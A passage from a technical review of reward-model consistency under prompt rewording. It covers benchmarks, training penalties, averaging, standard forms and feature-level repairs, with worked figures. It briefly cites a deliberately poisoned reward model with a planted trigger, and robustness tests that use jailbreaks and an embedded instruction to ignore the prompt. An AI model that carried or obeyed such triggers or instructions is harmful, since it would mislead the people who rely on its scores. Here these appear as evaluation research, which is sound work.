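Three of the four responses don't suit the prompt, yet the measure also counts the whole group as inconsistent if two of those three trade places. This matters little in practice, because best-of-n sampling shows the user only the top response. A developer who repeats this test should also count how often the top response changes.

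The very low figures for judges that rank all four responses at once need more caution. Zhou and Li blame the difficulty of the task, which they say amplifies small differences between prompts. But they also shuffled the responses before showing them to these judges, to even out any preference for a position in the list, so the order changed along with the wording. Without exact repeats, we can't tell how much of the inconsistency comes from paraphrase, from shuffling and from chance. A developer could find out by repeating the original prompt with the responses in the same order, then in a new order.

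Here too, inaccurate models could be relatively consistent. Two models trained by direct preference optimization picked the more suitable response in only 54 and 55 percent of pairs, hardly better than guessing. But they kept the same order for 56 and 59 percent of groups, about as often as the best reward model.

Some of the paraphrases are probably not equivalent to the original prompts. Zhou and Li kept those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.70 to the original and inspected a random fifth of the data by hand. Small changes are a bigger risk in this benchmark than in most because its prompts differ mainly in tone and implied reader, and a paraphrase can easily alter both.

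### Robots and the wording of a goal

Robot reward models offer a cleaner test. They evaluate a recording of a robot against an instruction, such as putting a bowl on a plate. The instruction corresponds to the prompt and the recording to the response. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 such methods. Some return the probability that the robot has finished the task, some a percentage of progress, and some a preference between two recordings.

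*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,390 recordings of real robots, labeled with their true progress. It pairs these with 21,673 verified paraphrases of the instructions, about nine for each recording. Some paraphrases change single words, some change the sentence structure, and others switch between describing an action and describing its goal.

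When a reward model judges a recording of a robot against a reworded instruction, there is little good reason for its score to change. The recording is identical, and its true score doesn't depend on taste. Whether the bowl is on the plate is a physical fact, regardless of whether the instruction said "put" or "place". A short command to a robot also reveals very little about the person who gave it, whereas the wording of a question about disk space can show how much the user knows. The exception is an instruction that is vague about the goal, because a paraphrase may narrow it to one of its possible meanings.

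Even so, general models that interpret images and text were often unstable. Jeung and colleagues found that a paraphrase alone could change the verdict on identical behavior from failure to success. The instability grew as the paraphrases moved further from the original wording, and neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced it. *GridWM-Judge*, a benchmark set in simple simulated worlds, also describes such judges' success-or-failure verdicts as brittle to harmless rewording.

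Dedicated reward models, trained on recordings with progress labels, were much more stable in Jeung and colleagues' tests. Similarly, in RMGAP, an 8-billion-parameter reward model kept its rankings far more often than general models many times its size. Wu and colleagues, however, found similar falls in classifiers and generative models. These results may not conflict, because their three generative models had also been trained specifically to judge responses. Training for the task seems to matter more than size, though none of these studies varied the training while holding everything else fixed.

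*D&A* (2026), which proposes a two-stage robot reward model, offers one possible explanation for the instability. When a model is given the intended task, it tends to describe the robot as accomplishing it, whatever actually happened. If so, the wording of the instruction affects the model's description of events before any scoring takes place. In the *D&A* design, one component describes the recording without the instruction, and another compares the description with the goal. The wording can still have some influence, because a list of objects drawn partly from the instruction guides the description. Nobody has yet shown that this design makes scores more stable under paraphrase.

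As with text, the harm an unstable score does depends on how the score is used. Some of the monitors that Liang and colleagues survey raise an alarm when a failure score crosses a threshold. If a paraphrase pushes the score across that threshold, the same movement triggers an alarm under one wording but not under the other.

The test needs progress labels because only a comparison with the robot's true progress can reveal a score that simply rises with time. Liang and colleagues note that such a score will agree with the order of frames in a successful recording. It would also stay the same when the instruction is reworded, since it ignores the instruction.

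### Models that score reasoning steps

Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole response, and rewording affects them differently from other reward models. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, tested five of them on 4,687 solutions to math problems, using changes meant to preserve the final answer. Padding a solution with steps that only restate earlier ones raised the score by more than a tenth in 47.6 percent of cases for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. If a model averages over steps, for example, adding two restatements scored at 0.9 to four steps that average 0.6 raises the average to 0.7, although the solution is no better. Shihab and colleagues also reordered steps, and removed the 11.3 percent of those cases in which human checkers judged the reasoning invalid. Ordinary rephrasing seems to do less damage. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward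 Under Attack*, found that it moved the scores of two process reward models by less than 0.1 in the great majority of cases. But when they replaced the question with an unrelated one, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B mostly kept its high scores. A model whose scores depend so little on the question will pass almost any test with reworded prompts.

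## Making a reward model more consistent

A developer can make a reward model more consistent by changing how it is trained, or by changing the scoring procedure without retraining it. Most published methods change the training, and nearly all of those reword the responses but not the prompts.

### A penalty for inconsistent scores

Wu and colleagues had a language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, paraphrase the responses in HelpSteer2. They then trained a reward model to match the human ratings and also to give each response and its paraphrase similar scores. For a prompt x, a response y with rating s, and a paraphrase y′ of that response, the loss is

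(r(x, y) − s)² + w · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))².

The first term is ordinary regression on ratings. The second penalizes differences between the two scores, and its weight w sets how much a difference adds to the loss compared with an error in predicting the rating. Wu and colleagues used w = 10. At that weight, a difference of 0.3 between the two scores adds about as much to the loss as missing the rating by 0.95.

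A simpler option is to treat the paraphrase as one more training example with the same rating:

(r(x, y) − s)² + (r(x, y′) − s)².

A model that could fit everything would make both scores equal to s under either loss. The losses differ when the model can't. Suppose the rating is 3. One reward model scores the response 3.5 and its paraphrase 2.5, and another scores both at 2. With the paraphrase as extra data, the first model has a loss of 0.5 and the second a loss of 2. With the penalty, the losses are 10.25 and 1. The penalty favors the consistent model even though its scores are further from the rating.

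Extra data also mildly penalizes the difference between the two scores. If a is the average of the two scores and d is their difference, the second loss equals 2(a − s)² + d²/2. The squared difference therefore counts a quarter as much as the squared error in the average, whereas in the first loss it counts roughly ten times as much as the squared error.

The penalty term doesn't use the rating, so a developer could also apply it to unrated responses. But neither loss guarantees consistency on text outside the training data.

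### What the penalty gained and lost

Wu and colleagues used reWordBench to compare both approaches with ordinary training. Each cell in this table shows the result for ordinary training, followed by the result for training with the penalty. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| RewardBench category | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on transformed pairs | Drop | Drop on paraphrases alone |
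|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 | 15.3 → 7.9 | 5.0 → 1.4 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 | 16.6 → 8.7 | 6.6 → 6.4 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 | 9.2 → 5.8 | 11.8 → 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 | 20.7 → 15.8 | 4.9 → 5.5 |

Wu and colleagues emphasize that the penalty roughly halved the drop in accuracy from original to transformed pairs on Chat Hard, the category of conversations with subtle differences between responses, but more than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original pairs. Accuracy fell by 4.2 points on original pairs and rose by 3.6 on transformed pairs. On Safety, accuracy fell on both, and the drop shrank only because accuracy on the original pairs fell further.

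Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the inputs the reward model will receive. For a mixture of text like the original pairs and text like the transformed ones, the penalty raises overall accuracy on Chat Hard only if transformed text makes up more than 54 percent of the mixture (4.2 / 7.8). The threshold is 42 percent for Chat and 35 percent for Reasoning. On Safety, the penalty doesn't raise overall accuracy for any mixture.

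Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on transformed pairs is the better guide to quality, because a model could do well on the original pairs by memorizing them. This is a fair point about RewardBench, whose math pairs contain a formatting clue to the right answer. But the transformed pairs include ciphers, jailbreaks and misleading code comments, which aren't typical of a reward model's inputs either.

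The most relevant results here, those on paraphrases, are mixed. The penalty trained the model only on paraphrases, yet the drop on paraphrases barely changed on Chat Hard and grew slightly on Reasoning. On Safety it shrank a lot, but adding the paraphrases as training data shrank it further, to 2.4 points. One possible reason for the mixed results is that the test also rewords the prompt, which the training never did. The penalty reduced the drop on the other transformations in every category. One of these tests puts the better response before the prompt with an instruction to ignore it, and the drop on that test shrank as the penalty's weight increased.

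Wu and colleagues also tested whether the more consistent reward model leads to better responses. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses to 2,985 prompts from RewardBench and 3,000 from UltraFeedback. They also fine-tuned a language model on the best of 64 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, then sampled from it once per prompt. With both methods, the penalized reward model led to responses that beat those from the ordinary one in every comparison, with win rates of up to 59 percent.

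Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged these comparisons and also wrote the paraphrases for training and testing. Wu and colleagues found that controlling for length didn't change the overall result, and automatic judges often agree with people about conversations. Still, a reward model trained on Llama's paraphrases might choose responses that Llama rates highly. With a win rate of only 59 percent, a panel of human judges would be worth the cost.

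### Training on reworded prompts

Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that they also tried paraphrasing the prompts, which did worse in preliminary experiments. The evidence that this kind of training works therefore comes from paraphrased responses, and we can learn little from it about whether a developer can make a reward model treat equivalent prompts alike.

The footnote doesn't explain the result. A bad paraphrase of a prompt may do more damage, because it changes what every response should be judged against. A model can also satisfy a penalty on prompts by paying less attention to the prompt, which makes its scores worse. A third possibility is that equal scores are the wrong target. For developers who use the scores only to compare responses to one prompt, the penalty should match the standard they need:

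| Standard | Penalty for prompts x and x′ | Gap goes from 1.0 to −0.5 | Both scores fall by 0.8 | Gap shrinks from 1.0 to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | Sum of the squared changes in score | 1.13 | 1.28 | 0.29 |
| Equal gaps | Squared change in the gap | 2.25 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Equal order | Minus the product of the two gaps, if they have opposite signs | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The first case is the invented ranking flip between "Name" and "Identify", and the other two use the invented scores from the comparison of standards. The equal-scores penalty is larger for a harmless shift in both scores than for the flip. But it's the only one of the three penalties that works for filtering across prompts, because the others ignore prompt offsets. The equal-order penalty falls to zero if either gap is zero, so training can eliminate it by making the model score the two responses equally, and only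 the loss on the labels counteracts this.

The weight should depend on how many labels the developer has. Suppose people rate one response under two wordings, with n ratings for each, and the two averages differ by 1 point. If the developer sums the squared errors and adds the penalty once, the fitted scores differ by

n / (n + 2w).

With w = 10, the difference is 0.05 points after one rating per wording, 0.5 after 20 and 0.83 after 100. The penalty has a large effect when there are few ratings and a smaller one as more come in. But if the developer adds the penalty again with each new pair of ratings, the difference stays at 0.05 however many ratings there are. The reward model would then treat the prompts as equivalent even after hundreds of ratings showed that they weren't.

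Most work on training with reworded prompts concerns language models that write answers, not reward models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) divides this work into three approaches. The first only adds reworded prompts to the training data. The second uses a contrastive loss, which makes the model's internal states similar for equivalent prompts and different for unrelated ones. The third penalizes differences between the model's outputs under different wordings. All three would carry over to reward models, and the third would be simpler there because a reward model outputs a single number instead of a distribution over texts.

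The quality of the rewordings matters for any of these approaches. *Co-rewarding* (2025) trains language models to reason with the help of rephrased math questions. It first used a 32-billion-parameter model to rephrase the questions, then tried versions with 8 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, and the rate of successful rephrasing fell each time. A developer who uses a smaller model to save money will therefore have to do more checking of the rewordings.

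Nobody appears to have published a full test of a reward model trained on reworded prompts. A developer could easily make the training data with the method Zhou and Li used for RMGAP. Because RMGAP's prompts differ in requested style as well as wording, data made this way would also include cases where the reward model's ranking should change. The developer should use new tasks, since training on RMGAP itself would ruin it as a test.

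### Averaging over several wordings

Instead of retraining the model, a developer can score each response under several wordings of the prompt and average the scores. If the score under one wording has variance s², and the scores under any two wordings have correlation ρ, the average over m wordings has variance

s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

Only the second part shrinks as m grows. The first part, which is common to all the wordings, contains real differences in quality but also any error the reward model repeats under every wording, such as a preference for long responses.

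In the paraphrase test by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, wording accounted for 1 to 5 percent of the variance in scores, which suggests that realistic values of ρ are 0.95 to 0.99. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, ρ is 0.97. If s² is 1, averaging over four wordings then lowers the variance from 1 to 0.9775, because the part that depends on the wording falls from 0.03 to 0.0075.

This makes the problem look too small to bother with, but the same model changed its ranking of four responses in 42 percent of the groups in RMGAP. Part of the explanation is that 53 percent of the variance in its HelpSteer2 scores lies between prompts and has no effect on rankings. Compared with the remaining 47 percent, the variance from wording is about 6 percent, so its standard deviation is about a quarter as large as that of the differences between responses to one prompt. That is enough to reorder responses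 that are close together. (Some of the variance from wording is prompt offset, which is harmless here.)

Averaging over wordings can help a lot with such pairs. Suppose the gap between two responses' scores varies across wordings, following a normal distribution with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A single wording then ranks the pair the wrong way 16 percent of the time, and two wordings disagree 27 percent of the time. If the developer instead averages over four independent wordings for each user, the average ranks the pair the wrong way 2 percent of the time, and two users get different rankings 4 percent of the time. But if the mean gap is zero, two separate averages disagree half the time no matter how many wordings each contains.

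The developer has to score all the candidate responses under the same wordings. With the invented scores for the ocean example, the short response averages 1.0 over the two wordings and the list averages 0.75, a gap of 0.25. If the developer scored the short response only under "Identify" and the list only under "Name", the gap would be 0.2, but part of that gap would come from the difference in prompt offsets.

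Averaging gives exact invariance only if equivalent prompts lead to the same set of wordings. If the set for "Name" and the set for "Identify" contain the same four prompts, then both averages are

[r(x₁, y) + r(x₂, y) + r(x₃, y) + r(x₄, y)] / 4,

and they must be equal. A paraphraser that starts from whatever the user typed will usually produce two different sets. The averages will then be closer than the original scores, but not identical.

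It also matters which part of the input varies. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) averages the reward for each step of a math solution over four templates that word the same instruction slightly differently. This reduces the effect of the developer's wording. But each template contains the math problem as the user wrote it, so two users who word the problem differently can still get different scores.

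Averaging over four wordings means that best-of-64 sampling takes 256 scorings instead of 64, and the prompt also has to be paraphrased. If that's too slow, the developer can compute the averages once for a large set of responses and train a new reward model to predict them from a single wording. The new model runs as fast as the old one, but it is no longer exactly invariant, because it may predict different averages for equivalent prompts.

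### Rewriting prompts into a standard form

A cheaper way to make scores consistent is to rewrite each prompt before scoring. If N(x) is the standard form of prompt x, the developer uses the score r(N(x), y). Two prompts get exactly the same scores whenever

N(x) = N(x′).

Fixed rules can guarantee that a reward model gives the same score to prompts with certain small differences. A program that converts British spelling to American, removes extra spaces and replaces look-alike letters will turn many equivalent prompts into the same text. No such rule will turn both "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" and "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea" into one sentence, so the developer needs a language model to do it. The language model might turn the first into "List two ocean animals" and the second into "List two sea animals", and the reward model could still score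 them differently.

A developer should measure the flip rate after rewriting, because an estimate based on how often rewriting gives equivalent prompts the same form will probably be too low. Suppose the ranking flips for 10 percent of equivalent prompt pairs, and rewriting gives both prompts the same form in 80 percent of pairs. The flip rate would fall to 2 percent if the remaining pairs were typical, but the pairs a language model fails to unify are likely to differ more in wording and so to flip more often.

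A standard form also determines which prompts count as equivalent, because prompts with the same form belong to the same class. Each prompt has only one form, so a series of small changes can't make prompts with different forms equivalent. Anyone can inspect the boundaries between classes by looking at the forms.

Rewriting prompts into a standard form can remove something that matters. If both disk space questions become "List directories by size on Linux.", the reward model can no longer distinguish the novice from the expert. If the rewriting step drops the word "two" from the ocean prompt, the model will judge every response against the wrong request. A consistency test won't find either error, because each affects equivalent prompts in the same way.

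Modrzejewski and Radzikowski in effect tested the most extreme standard form by replacing every prompt with a fixed instruction such as "Please respond." On HelpSteer, the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating fell from a range of 0.40 to 0.58 with the original prompts to a range of −0.03 to 0.15 with the fixed instruction. This scheme would give a response the same score for every rewording of a prompt, but also for every unrelated prompt.

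Standard forms work best when the developer knows all the prompts in advance, as in most reinforcement learning. The developer can then group the equivalent prompts, check the groups by hand and choose one wording in each group for scoring. The language model still receives the original wordings, and only the reward model receives the chosen one. A given response then gets exactly the same score under every wording in a group, without a paraphraser at scoring time. Averaging over all the wordings in a group would be equally exact and depend less on one choice of wording, but scoring would take more compute.

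### Correcting internal features

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* tries to repair a reward model's internal processing without retraining the model. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates a model's internal state into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number tends to track one recognizable feature of the text, which makes it easier to find the features behind a ranking flip.

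*Preference Instability in Reward Models* compares the features for original responses with those for altered ones that made the reward model reverse its ranking. The alterations are paraphrases of the responses, added phrases that praise or criticize a response, and a trigger in the prompt that one deliberately poisoned model had learned to react to. The first repair, called feature steering, finds the features that become most active on altered text and suppresses them. The second, called residual correction, leaves the internal state alone and adds a correction to the final score:

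corrected score = r(x, y) + c(x, y).

The correction c(x, y) is a weighted sum of the normalized features plus a constant. Training sets the weights to restore the right order in altered pairs, while a penalty keeps the correction close to zero on the original pairs.

The table gives results for paraphrased responses from Anthropic's conversation dataset. The tests included only pairs that the reward model ranked correctly before the paraphrase and incorrectly after it, so without a repair the first column of figures would be 0 and the second would be 100.

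| Reward model | Repair | Reversed pairs restored | Original pairs still correct | Accuracy on RewardBench 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | Feature steering | 29.5% | 85.8% | 87.0 → 81.4 |
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | Residual correction | 20.5% | 93.8% | 87.0 → 87.1 |
| Skywork, 4 billion parameters | Feature steering | 44.0% | 76.8% | 83.0 → 59.6 |
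| Skywork, 4 billion parameters | Residual correction | 33.3% | 93.5% | 83.0 → 83.0 |

Feature steering restored more of the reversed pairs but badly damaged the smaller model. Residual correction did less damage but left most of the reversals in place. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it restored 20.5 percent of the reversed pairs and broke 6.2 percent of the others. At those rates, it helps only if more than 23 percent of pairs are reversed (6.2 / 26.7). Reversals would be much rarer in normal use than in the test, because the researchers searched for paraphrases that caused them. The net harm may be smaller than these figures imply, since the test left out pairs that the model originally ranked wrongly and the correction might have fixed. The steady accuracy on RewardBench 2 suggests something like this.

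Residual correction did better on a dataset of factual questions, where it corrected between 52 and 82 percent of paraphrase reversals. It also did better on reversals caused by added phrases, correcting between 81 and 100 percent of them across both datasets. These are easier to correct because added phrases have the same clear effect on every response.

It's also unclear what the features detect. For the larger Skywork model, a classifier using them distinguished reversed pairs from original ones about 95 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent using the raw internal state. But GPT-4o wrote all the paraphrases, so the classifier may partly be detecting GPT-4o's style. Researchers could check this by testing it on GPT-4o paraphrases that did not reverse the ranking.

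Only the test with the planted trigger changed the prompt. Feature steering corrected about 95 percent of the reversals in that test, but a single planted trigger has little in common with the many ways to reword a question. For ordinary rewordings, a developer would need to collect examples that reverse the ranking and learn a new correction from them.

### Adding comparisons that target the model's mistakes

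*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, which adds artificial comparisons to the training data. A language model first lists the qualities that should decide between two answers, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to make one quality better or worse, and the developer labels the better version as preferred. These comparisons train the reward model to respond to those qualities.

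To teach it what should not, Srivastava and colleagues take two answers, attach them to an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. For a score gap Δ, the loss on a tie is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

With a 50/50 target, the loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two answers get equal rewards, and it rises to 0.81 when their rewards differ by 1. Neither answer helps with the unrelated question, so a large gap in reward would have to come from something like length or formatting. The developer doesn't need to know which of these features the reward model relies on.

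Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback with these additions. In the conventional design built on Gemma-2-9B, Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 79.1 percent to 85.5 percent. RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons, reached 83.5 percent. Crome did much better than RRM on Safety (84.1 against 73.1). On Chat Hard it did worse than RRM (65.8 against 69.2), although both beat ordinary training.

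They also rebuilt reWordBench, which its creators had not yet released. In a version of the reward model that compares two responses directly, Crome was more accurate than the alternatives on 21 of 23 transformations. But its accuracy fell by 19.8 percent from RewardBench to reWordBench, close to RRM's 21.5 percent, so most of Crome's advantage over RRM on transformed text comes from being more accurate in general. This is still better than the result of Wu and colleagues' penalty on Chat Hard, where consistency improved partly because accuracy on the original pairs fell.

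Srivastava and colleagues also replaced the unrelated-question ties with ties between an answer and its paraphrase. The reward model did better than without any ties, but other kinds of tie gave the best results on both benchmarks. They suggest that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content, and that paraphrases don't vary in the same ways as the responses a reward model scores in use. Both problems would also affect paraphrased prompts.

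Crome needs a language model to write the new comparisons, though perhaps not a very strong one. When the open model Gemma-3-27B replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash, accuracy on reWordBench was still 67.9 percent, compared with 64.7 for RRM and 60.0 for ordinary training. Crome never shows the reward model two wordings of the same prompt, so any gain in consistency between equivalent prompts would be a side effect.

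Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use a reward model's own scores to find its mistakes. Their method, REFORM, uses the scores to steer a well-behaved language model's choice of words toward a low-scoring response. This should produce a good response that the reward model underrates. REFORM also steers a language model trained on reversed preferences toward high scores, which produces bad responses that the reward model overrates. Pathmanathan and Huang add both kinds of response to the training data with the correct labels and retrain the reward model.

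They applied this to the 5 percent of training pairs with the lowest loss, since earlier work suggested that such pairs strongly influence what the model learns. The training set for Anthropic's conversation data grew from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, whereas RRM needed 340,296. On average, the new reward models lost less accuracy when the researchers made responses wordier, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled words, but did slightly worse with altered capitalization.

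Accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell from 63.28 to 62.69 percent on the Anthropic data and from 68.75 to 67.01 percent on the other dataset. Each test used 512 pairs, so the drops amount to three and nine fewer correct pairs. The true drop could be zero or a few percentage points.

Pathmanathan and Huang say they can't find every possible failure and don't claim robustness to paraphrases in different styles. A developer could adapt their approach to prompts by searching for rewordings that flip the ranking, then adding them to the training data with the original label. People would have to check these rewordings first, or the reward model would learn to ignore differences that should matter.

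### Choosing a method

The first thing to settle is whether the developer knows the prompts in advance, because that decides whether exact invariance is practical.

| Situation | Method to try first | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed dataset of prompts | One chosen wording for each checked group | Identical scores within a group | Checking the groups |
| New prompts, with computing power to spare | Averaging over several wordings | Less variation, but identical scores only for identical sets | One scoring for each wording |
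| New prompts that need fast scoring | A penalty during training | Nothing outside the training data | Retraining, and perhaps some accuracy |
| A model that the developer can't retrain, with a known failure | Residual correction | Nothing | Access to the model's internal state, and examples of the failure |
| Failures that the developer can't yet describe | Crome or REFORM | Nothing | Generating and checking new comparisons |

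A developer who can reach the reward model only through a service that returns scores is limited to averaging scores across equivalent prompts and converting prompts to a standard form. Cleaning up spacing and look-alike letters takes so little work that it should always come first.

The choice of method also depends on how much consistency is required. For best-of-n sampling, it is enough to penalize changes in the score gaps between responses, or in their order, when the prompt is reworded. For filtering across prompts, a model that already ranks responses consistently may only need a correction to its average score for each wording, without retraining.

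The number of labels matters most for the training penalty, which should get weaker as labels accumulate. If there are too few labels to measure accuracy at all, a penalty is risky, because the developer would see consistency improve but not the resulting loss of accuracy.

Developers should also compare any method with ordinary training on the same budget. Dedicated robot reward models were more stable under rewording than general models, apparently without a special method for it, so more labels or a better starting model may improve consistency as much as a penalty does. The test rewordings should come from a different paraphraser than the one used in training, because otherwise the reward model may only have learned how one paraphraser rewrites text.

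## Checking that the model still responds to changes in meaning

A reward model that ignored the prompt would pass every test with reworded prompts. Its score would depend only on the response, r(x, y) = g(y), so any two prompts would give identical scores, gaps and rankings. For example, "Dolphin and shark." would score the same whether the prompt asked for two ocean animals or a poem about autumn.

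Such a model might still do fairly well on an ordinary benchmark, because the better response is often also better written or more complete. The fault shows up when a change of prompt should reverse the ranking of two responses. Suppose response a is better under prompt x and response b is better under prompt z. A model that ignores the prompt ranks them the same way both times, so it gets one of the two right, and its accuracy on such cases is 50 percent however good g is.

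Few real reward models are that extreme, although one of the process reward models that Tiwari and colleagues tested came close. A developer who tests for consistency therefore also has to test sensitivity, meaning how the reward model responds to changes that alter what the prompt asks.

### How invariance can go too far

The general argument comes from work on image classifiers. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies small changes that alter what an image shows but not the classifier's answer. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but classifiers trained to resist small changes still answer 3. Earlier research had mostly focused on the opposite error, in which a tiny change alters the answer but not what the image shows.

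Developers usually make an image classifier robust by requiring the same answer for every image within some distance ε of a training image. Let ε* be the distance from that training image to the nearest image with a different correct answer. If the distance measure doesn't match human judgment, some images with the same correct answer as the training image lie further away than ε*. The classifier may still get those images wrong if ε is smaller than ε*, but a larger ε forces it to get the nearest image with a different correct answer wrong, so no choice of ε rules out both errors.

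Prompts have the same problem. "Name three animal species that live in the ocean." differs from the original ocean prompt by one word but asks for something else. "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea." asks for the same thing as the original, though it shares few words with it. If a developer measures distance by shared words, any limit loose enough to include this paraphrase also includes the prompt that asks for three species.

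A better distance measure would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as the original task. Anyone with a perfect measure could classify a new image by copying the label of the nearest labeled image. Similarly, a developer with a perfect measure of whether two prompts call for the same ranking could copy rankings from known prompts to new ones, which is much of what a reward model is used for.

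They also tested a classifier that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87 percent of test images, to keep its correct original answer as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that limit, an automated method changed which digit people saw in 37 percent of images, and changes made by hand did so in 88 percent. The classifier agreed with people on 60 percent of the automatically changed images and 12 percent of those changed by hand. People still saw the original digit in almost exactly those shares of images, so the guarantee held, and the classifier was wrong because it kept its original answer when the digit had changed.

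The trade-off comes from using distance as a stand-in for meaning. If every change within the distance limit preserves the correct answer, a classifier can resist all of them without making the opposite error. A developer who trains only on checked rewordings therefore doesn't have to lose sensitivity, but may still lose some. Wu and colleagues' training penalty lowered accuracy on original pairs in all four categories. This is consistent with lost sensitivity but could have other causes.

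### Similar prompts that need different answers

Shen and colleagues built Contrast Instructions, the benchmark with the two questions about primary colors, to test whether reward models respond to such differences. They released it in 2023 and published it at a conference in 2024. They call the ability it measures "consistency", which this discussion calls sensitivity. A model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly invariant to rewording but would fail their test.

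In one example, prompt A asks what RAM stands for in computing and prompt B asks what ROM stands for. Response a is "Random Access Memory." and response b is "Read-Only Memory." The benchmark has two measures, each the share of examples that satisfy an inequality:

response consistency: r(A, a) > r(A, b)

instruction consistency: r(A, a) > r(B, a)

Shen and colleagues took the examples from four datasets, covering technical questions, translation, summaries and paraphrases of tweets. They trained reward models with 7 billion parameters on each dataset, using the ordinary pairwise loss. The table shows averages over the four datasets:

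| Judge | Response consistency | Instruction consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary reward model | 53.6% | 49.4% |
| Reward model with both remedies | 57.3% | 54.1% |
| People | 82.8% | 81.7% |

On standard test pairs from the same datasets, the ordinary reward models chose the preferred response 75.6 percent of the time. A developer could not have told from that figure alone that the models could barely match answers to similar questions.

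The human figures come from a majority vote of three of the researchers on 100 examples. They fall well short of 100 percent, probably because some examples have no clear answer. In one, both tweets report that the football player EJ Manuel will be the first quarterback picked, and either paraphrase nearly fits both tweets.

Instruction consistency is harder to interpret because it compares scores for different prompts, and a large prompt offset could decide the comparison regardless of the response. The result of 49.4 percent means that the scores changed with the prompt, but no more often in the right direction than in the wrong one. If the scores had not depended on the prompt, r(A, a) and r(B, a) would have been equal, no example would have satisfied the inequality, and the result would have been 0.

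A developer can avoid the problem with offsets by measuring how far the score gap moves:

[r(A, a) − r(A, b)] − [r(B, a) − r(B, b)].

Each prompt's offset cancels, and so does any general advantage one response has over the other, such as better writing. The result is positive when changing the prompt moves the gap between the responses' scores in the right direction, and 0 for a model that ignores the prompt.

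Shen and colleagues proposed two remedies. ConvexDA makes five copies of each training example with some words in the responses replaced by synonyms, picks one that lies at the edge of the group in an encoder's representation, and trains on it in place of the original. At scoring time, RewardFusion averages a response's score with the scores of very similar training examples. Together they closed only about an eighth of the gap to human performance on response consistency and a seventh on instruction consistency. ConvexDA alone also raised both measures slightly, which is modest evidence that training on rewordings need not make a model less sensitive to changes in meaning.

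They also tested whether a more sensitive reward model produces a better chatbot. They fine-tuned a reward model on examples in the benchmark's format, taken from the technical questions, without using either remedy. They then trained one chatbot with this reward model and another with the ordinary one, and people compared the two chatbots' answers to 500 questions. People preferred the first chatbot's answer 42.2 percent of the time and the second's 31.1 percent, and were unsure about the rest. People also rated the first chatbot's answers as more useful (57.8 against 50.9 percent), but rated the two chatbots' answers as about equally relevant and factual.

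This is encouraging, but it compares only two chatbots. The reward models were also trained on different examples, so some of the benefit may come from the extra examples rather than from greater sensitivity.

### Results for newer reward models

Nobody appears to have published results for newer reward models on Contrast Instructions, but newer benchmarks test something similar. In Zhou and Li's RMGAP, the best reward model picked the more suitable of two responses 70 percent of the time. That is much better than the 2023 result, though RMGAP's prompts also make the desired kind of response clearer.

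One category of *RewardBench 2* (2025) adds a precise constraint to each prompt, such as "Answer without the letter u". Only one of the four responses meets it. The benchmark's creators checked by hand that meeting the constraint didn't otherwise make the response worse, so a model that ignored it should choose correctly about 25 percent of the time. In results listed by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, six widely used reward models score between 30 and 49 percent. The best of them, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scores 98 percent on the reasoning category of the original RewardBench.

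These low results may arise more because reward models can't check the constraints than because they ignore them. A model could register the constraint and still be unable to tell whether a long answer contains a "u". To separate the two explanations, a developer could use constraints that are easy to check, such as a request for a table, and score the same four responses with and without the constraint. The score gap between the response that complies and the others should widen when the constraint is present.

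### Removing the problem from a math solution

One study suggests that reward models for math hardly need the prompt. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) deleted the problem and had the models score the solution alone. This changed the scores less than attaching the wrong problem or changing the numbers in the right one. The researchers conclude that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is coherent, and that earlier accounts overstate how far these models understand the problem.

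They also used the scores to choose among several solutions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four math benchmarks. The reward model chose among 16 solutions in the Skywork rows and 8 in the Llama rows.

| Reward model | Without selection | Correct problem | Problem removed | Wrong problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
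| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama, scores whole solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama, scores each step | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

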